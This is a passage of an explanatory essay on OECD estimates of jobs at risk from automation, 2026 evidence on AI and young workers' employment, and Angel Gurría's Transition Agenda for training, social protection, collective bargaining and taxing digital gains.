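The new figure comes from a new survey of experts. In *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, Lassébie and Quintini (2022) asked them about roughly 100 separate skills and abilities instead of whole occupations. According to the South China Morning Post (2023), occupations were at highest risk if they used more than 25 skills that the experts thought easy to automate. The 14% counts jobs above a certain probability of automation, while the 27% counts jobs that use many automatable skills, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless.

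The new definition makes "highest risk" sound worse than it is. Lassébie and Quintini found that only 18% to 27% of the skills needed in these occupations were highly automatable, and they expected the jobs to be reorganised rather than disappear. The approach still improved on the 2013 judgements it replaced, because it showed directly which parts of a job were exposed. But it was out of date almost immediately, since the experts had answered before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

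At that point AI had had little visible effect on employment. The chapter reviewing the evidence in the same *Employment Outlook* was titled "Artificial intelligence and jobs: No signs of slowing labour demand (yet)" (Green, 2023).

### Are young workers the first to lose out?

That "yet" is now disputed in the case of people starting their careers. Two publications from summer 2026 reach different conclusions, though they contradict each other less than their headlines suggest.

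In *From resilience to risk*, the first chapter of its 2026 *Employment Outlook*, the OECD (2026) finds that young graduates have become more likely to be unemployed relative to the rest of the working-age population. It thinks large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, have played a limited part so far, mainly because the graduates' gap was already widening before the pandemic in every country studied. The gap did not start growing faster when firms began using language models heavily, between mid-2023 and early 2024. Job adverts in occupations exposed to language models also show no break at the end of 2023 compared with adverts in less exposed ones, and the same is true of junior positions in the United States.

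The unemployment gap for young people without degrees began rising in the United States around early 2024, which would fit an effect of AI, but it stayed flat in Canada and the euro area and fell in Australia from mid-2024. The OECD points instead to a weaker economy, which hits new entrants first, and to long-term changes such as companies sending digital work abroad. It calls its conclusion preliminary and accepts that broad averages could hide large effects in particular occupations.

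Looking for a sudden change in the national unemployment trend is a crude way to detect effects that may have begun gradually in a few occupations. The OECD also dates firms' use of AI from when they hire people with AI skills, which can miss companies that give their staff chatbots without hiring specialists.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, study the occupations where an effect should appear. They use monthly records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees at a fixed set of firms, and sort occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their headline figure is the resulting 19% shortfall in the exposed groups, compared with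 keeping pace with the others (89 young workers rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. The shortfall comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from firing them. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment has held steady or grown where they mostly use AI as an aid.

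Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether AI caused the divergence between exposed and other occupations. Some of it began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The OECD, which cites the 2025 version of their work, also notes that exposed occupations are common in finance, information and professional services, where firms cut hiring quickly when interest rates rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer this last point fairly well in the 2026 version. The gap persists when they control for exposure to interest rates, and it has kept widening long after rates peaked. An ordinary downturn also doesn't easily explain why the damage is greatest where AI automates tasks.

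Both sets of findings can be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job may take a job in a shop, which reduces employment in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. AI most likely explains some of the 19% in the United States, and only a small part of the longer rise in graduate unemployment across rich countries. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes in a policy brief that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. The OECD lists several studies that found no significant effect.

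### Why AI has undermined the 2018 ranking

The case of young programmers is a problem for Gurría's figures, whatever its cause, because the 2018 model put computing professionals among the safer occupations. It also put customer service clerks slightly below the average risk. Both occupations are now standard examples of work exposed to AI.

Professionals looked safe because their jobs rely heavily on originality, persuasion and negotiation. The model treated these as bottlenecks to automation and lowered the score of any job that required them, because machines were bad at them in 2013. Language models can now draft a legal argument, design an advert or answer an angry customer, and AI agents can work through programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which AI matched or beat experienced professionals on nearly half of a set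 of economically valuable tasks, and AI systems have improved since.

The length of these tasks matters because professional jobs were protected when a machine could write only one paragraph or one function at a time. A person still had to plan the work, notice mistakes and combine the results. An AI that can do the whole sequence takes over some of that work too. The physical bottlenecks have eased more slowly. A language model can't clean around furniture or fix the pipes under a sink, and robots remain far less widespread than chatbots.

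AI is now good at some of the abilities that had made jobs look safe, so the OECD would have to change its ranking of jobs by risk as well as raise the 14%. It partly foresaw this, warning in a heading of its 2018 brief that the tasks AI and robots could not do were "shrinking rapidly". Lassébie and Quintini still found in 2022 that highly skilled occupations were less at risk, although they reported that machines could now perform several high-level cognitive skills.

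The 2018 study did find that young people were most at risk, but for a different reason. Quintini's slides mention disappearing student jobs and entry positions, and the risk was highest in the jobs that teenagers do. The young workers in the ADP data are in their early twenties, and many are in occupations that normally require a degree. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures. New graduates have plenty of this knowledge but little of the experience older colleagues have gained on the job.

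Workers exposed to AI will not necessarily lose their jobs either, and programmers could keep theirs in the same three ways as the packer. Exposure could even raise demand for programmers if cheaper software leads firms to order much more of it. But rerunning the 2018 model on newer survey data would not settle which occupations are most at risk, because it would still reproduce a group of experts' 2013 judgments about what machines could do.

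## What did Gurría want governments to do for workers, and how did he tie AI to inclusive growth?

Gurría treated the forecasts of lost and changed jobs as a reason for governments to act. In his preface to the OECD's 2019 *Employment Outlook*, he wrote that "the future of work is in our hands" and that it would depend largely on the policies countries chose. He called for a "Transition Agenda for a Future that Works for All" and warned that some existing policies might need an overhaul.

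### How he thought inequality would grow

Gurría feared that as technology took over middle-skilled work, people who would once have had a steady office or factory job would end up in precarious ones, with low pay and little access to benefits, training or a union. They would then be badly placed to cope when their new tasks were automated too.

Gurría said that low-skilled adults were 40 percentage points less likely than high-skilled adults to take part in training, so if 60 in 100 high-skilled adults trained, about 20 in 100 low-skilled adults did. He also said that in some countries, "non-standard" workers (such as the self-employed, temps and part-timers) were 40–50% less likely than standard employees to get any income support when out of work. This second gap is relative, so if 60 in 100 standard employees got support, 30 to 36 in 100 non-standard workers would.

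Gurría thought people left in this position would lose faith in government. He cited an OECD survey in which more than half of respondents said they did not get a fair share of benefits for the taxes they paid, and nearly three in four wanted their government to do more to protect them. The survey is good evidence of discontent, but it doesn't show that technology caused it.

Gurría overstated the change when he wrote that "long-term employment is disappearing". In the overview of the same report, the OECD found that full-time, permanent jobs were still the most common kind and likely to remain so. Platform work, in which people find jobs through an app or website, made up only 0.5% to 1% of employment, according to OECD data cited in *OECD's Employment Outlook calls for a "Transition Agenda that Works for All"* (2019) by TUAC, the committee through which trade unions advise the OECD.

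The overview also attributes the rapid growth of non-standard work in several countries mainly to tax and regulation that made it cheaper to hire people as self-employed. This weakens Gurría's claim that technology creates precarious jobs, but is some of the best evidence for his larger claim that policy determines the future of work.

### What the Transition Agenda contained

Employment services usually step in once someone is unemployed. Gurría wanted them to act sooner, while people losing their jobs still had time to prepare for another. For adult learning, the OECD suggested short modules that fit around work and family, formal recognition of skills learned on the job, and subsidies for the people least able to pay.

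He also wanted social protection to follow workers from job to job. In most systems, people build up rights as employees and can lose them when they become self-employed. Under the agenda, means tests would also respond faster when someone's income fell. Gurría favoured adding some universal support to targeted benefits. The OECD rejected replacing most of the system with a universal basic income, which it thought would be either very expensive or bad for the poorest.

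The last part was collective bargaining and "social dialogue", meaning regular talks between unions, employers and often governments. A union can negotiate over retraining or working hours before new technology arrives, and an agreement can suit a particular industry better than a general law. But Gurría was relying on an institution in decline, since the share of workers covered by collective agreements had fallen from 45% in 1985 to 32% in 2016.

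### One worker under both systems

A woman with few qualifications might type up shop receipts for an online platform until software can read them. Because she was never formally employed, she would get less work each week instead of being dismissed.

In many countries, a self-employed typist has little or no unemployment insurance. Her right to training is weak because it often depends on how long someone has been an employee. Employment services design their courses and counselling for people who have lost a standard job. She can't easily join with other typists to demand better rates, because competition law may treat them as separate businesses fixing prices.

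Under the OECD's proposals, the first step would be to check whether a platform worker is really self-employed. If the platform sets her pay and she can't send someone else to do the work, she may actually be an employee. The OECD wanted easier ways for workers to challenge their status and higher penalties for firms that misclassify them.

Her case might still fall in what the OECD calls the "grey zone" between employment and self-employment. Governments would then extend rights such as unemployment insurance and collective bargaining to people like her, and decide which duties fall on the platform and which on its clients. She could claim support while partly out of work. She might also have an individual learning account, which is a training budget that stays with her when she changes jobs, and face-to-face advice on how to use it.

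This would be a real improvement, but early help is the hardest part to deliver in her case. An employer planning redundancies can warn the employment service months ahead, whereas the platform has no staff to make redundant and may not know which typists depend on it for a living.

Retraining could also take her a long time. At the launch of the OECD's 2019 *Skills Outlook*, Gurría said that "skills make the difference between staying ahead of the wave and falling behind". Modern Diplomacy's *Governments should step up their efforts to give people skills* (2019) reports the study's estimate that, for 54% of occupations at high risk of automation, workers would need substantial training to move to a safer and better job. The training would take less than a year for some and longer for others. She would need an income while she trained, as well as a course.

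### How this became part of his case for human-centred AI

Gurría linked digital technology to inclusive growth before he spoke much about AI. In Hamburg in 2017, he told G20 leaders that digital technology could revive weak productivity but might also deepen social and economic divides. He said household internet access ranged from 99% in some G20 countries to 20% in others. He asked leaders to connect people, teach them skills and support women and girls online, as part of a G20 goal to cut the gender gap in labour force participation by 25% by 2025. The aim was growth whose benefits were "widely shared".

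The OECD applied this to labour policy in its 2018 Jobs Strategy, its general advice to governments on employment. It had stressed flexible markets in the 1990s, but according to Emerging Europe's *OECD: The changing world of work needs a new jobs strategy*, it now found that countries that also promoted job quality and inclusion, such as Denmark and Sweden, did better than those that focused mainly on flexibility. It advised governments to "protect workers rather than jobs", which means letting declining jobs go while supporting the people who held them. When he launched the strategy, Gurría asked governments to concentrate on people at risk of being left behind.

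The comparison between countries is suggestive, but the four that the OECD singled out are all Nordic and have much else in common, including strong unions. This makes it hard to know how much of their success another country could match by adopting their labour policies.

In his London keynote of September 2019, Gurría made preparing workers one of three priorities for human-centred AI, alongside raising productivity and helping the environment. In the published version, he warned that AI might speed up automation and increase inequality. He called lifelong learning an imperative for everyone, "particularly low-skilled workers", and wanted schools to teach social and emotional skills as well as technical ones. On this view, even a fair, safe and transparent AI system would not be human-centred if most of the gains went to people who were already well off.

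The advice on social skills has some experimental support, though the experiments don't show that these skills will protect people from AI. In a chapter of the 2026 *Employment Outlook*, Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz describe a trial in five Indian garment factories, where workers randomly chosen for training in these skills became 13.5% more productive. Experiments with recent graduates in developing countries have had mixed results, and one found no effect on employment.

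Governments formally accepted the link between AI and labour policy. In a joint assessment, the International Trade Union Confederation and TUAC (ITUC/TUAC, 2019) noted that the G20 AI Principles call for sharing productivity gains and for a fair transition for workers through social dialogue. But they complained that the Osaka leaders' declaration left these points out of its main text and didn't mention collective bargaining.

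### What unions and employers made of it

TUAC welcomed the Transition Agenda, which it had been requesting for years. It mainly complained that the OECD had not explained how governments would manage and pay for the transitions. It also wanted more support for industry-wide bargaining. A small firm may refuse to train its staff in case a rival hires them away, but an industry-wide agreement can make all firms contribute. TUAC also objected to the OECD's call for "continuous innovation" in employment contracts, since firms often use new kinds of contract to avoid their obligations.

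The complaint about money was fair. Stefano Scarpetta, then the OECD's director for employment, admitted in his editorial for the 2019 report that the agenda could be costly and that many public budgets were already under pressure. Neither he nor Gurría estimated the cost in the texts they signed. Some proposals, such as enforcing the rules on false self-employment, were cheap, but training and social protection were not.

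Employers also want more training, but on different terms from unions. Business at OECD (2026), which represents employers at the organisation, responded to the 2026 *Employment Outlook* by calling for targeted retraining and "more flexible and predictable labour market frameworks". TUAC's *Employment Outlook 2026* (2026) called for a collectively bargained right to training, with paid leave to use it. In 2019, Gurría took a position somewhere between the two, asking governments to balance flexibility and mobility with job stability.

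Much of this disagreement is about who decides which workers get trained. Lassébie and colleagues find that employer-funded training is associated with high wage gains, perhaps because employers know which skills they need, but perhaps also because they choose their most promising staff. Managers and professionals train more than people in low-skilled jobs, so leaving the choice to employers may produce useful courses but miss many of the people Gurría was worried about.

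### Does retraining reach the people who need it?

So far, job-related learning mostly doesn't reach adults with the lowest literacy. *Who is missing out?*, a chapter of a 2025 OECD report on adult learning, reports that 23% of them took part in the year before the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, against 61% of those with the highest literacy. The 38-point gap is close to the 40 points Gurría quoted, and the OECD finds no significant change on average over the decade.

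Other gaps have narrowed, such as the one between graduates and people who did not finish secondary school. The reason is discouraging, though. As the OECD's *Trends in Adult Learning* explains, this is often because the people who used to train most now train less. About 40% of adults take part each year, and of the countries surveyed only Ireland and Estonia have seen significant growth. (The survey's questions on training also changed between rounds, so the trends are less certain than the current gaps.)

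Most courses are also far too short to prepare someone for a new occupation. About 42% of job-related courses outside formal education last a day or less, and another 40% last no more than a week. The most common subject is health and safety, which is useful but won't train a receipt typist to work as a care worker or an electrician.

Lassébie and colleagues do find that people who took organised courses of this kind, which don't lead to a formal qualification, earn about 6.2% more than similar people who didn't, and that very short courses are associated with wages about as high as longer ones. They compared workers at one point in time, so they can't establish that the training raised anyone's pay. The result held with a better comparison group of people who had wanted to train but were prevented by something unexpected. Even so, taking a short course that helps someone earn more in an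 existing job differs from retraining for a new one.

Cost and lack of time keep many people out of training, but half of all adults neither trained nor wanted to. More funding alone is unlikely to change that. The OECD's *What can be done?* also records that governments have struggled to keep their more generous schemes going.

| Country | Support offered | Outcome by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2 to 12 months of paid educational leave | Abolished; it mainly helped people already secure in work |
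| Finland | 55–70% of previous pay during study leave | Abolished from August 2024 |
| Netherlands | Up to €1,000 a year for courses | Began in 2022; suspended in 2023 over cost and doubts about the courses |
| Sweden | Up to 80% of pay for 44 weeks of study | Running since 2022, but may miss the workers most affected |
| France | €500–800 a year in a personal learning account | Running since 2015, funded by a levy on companies |

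The Swedish scheme comes closest to what a displaced worker needs, because it replaces most of her pay for long enough to learn a new occupation. But applicants must be at least 27 and have eight years of work experience. That excludes people in their early twenties, the group whose employment has fallen furthest behind in American jobs exposed to AI. Gurría likewise designed the Transition Agenda mainly for people moving between jobs, and its early help, employer training and portable benefits do little for graduates looking for their first job.

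The OECD's advice has changed little since. Its *Skills in the AI age*, published in July 2026, again recommends lifelong learning and employer-led training, according to MLex's *Governments must help workers better adapt to changes in AI age* (2026). *Skills in the AI Age*, a summary by Malta's digital authority (MDIA), also lists targeted help for displaced workers. These may well be the right policies, but employer-led training already favours the better paid, and repeating the advice won't change that. The survey interviews date from 2022 and 2023, so they can't show whether firms have trained more widely since generative AI spread.

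### Taxing the gains and owning the machines

Gurría's OECD addressed the taxation of digital companies. In Hamburg he told leaders not to think about tax policy only in terms of physical borders, and in Osaka the G20 adopted a work plan on taxing the digital economy that countries had negotiated at the OECD. Scarpetta suggested that measures against tax avoidance by multinationals could help pay for the Transition Agenda, and raised the idea of selling permits for automated operations such as driverless trucks. The OECD also asked governments to consider whether firms that replace much of their workforce with robots or AI pay a fair share of the cost of social protection.

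Gurría said much less about who should own AI. In the preface and the London editorial, he discussed skills, benefits and bargaining, but not whether workers or the public should hold a stake in the companies that profit from automation. This matters if AI shifts income from wages to profits. Retraining may help the receipt typist compete for another job, but it gives her no claim on the profits from the software. Governments could tax those profits and pass some of the money on to her through benefits. Collective bargaining could win her a share directly, but only if she gains the right to bargain and finds a union to join.
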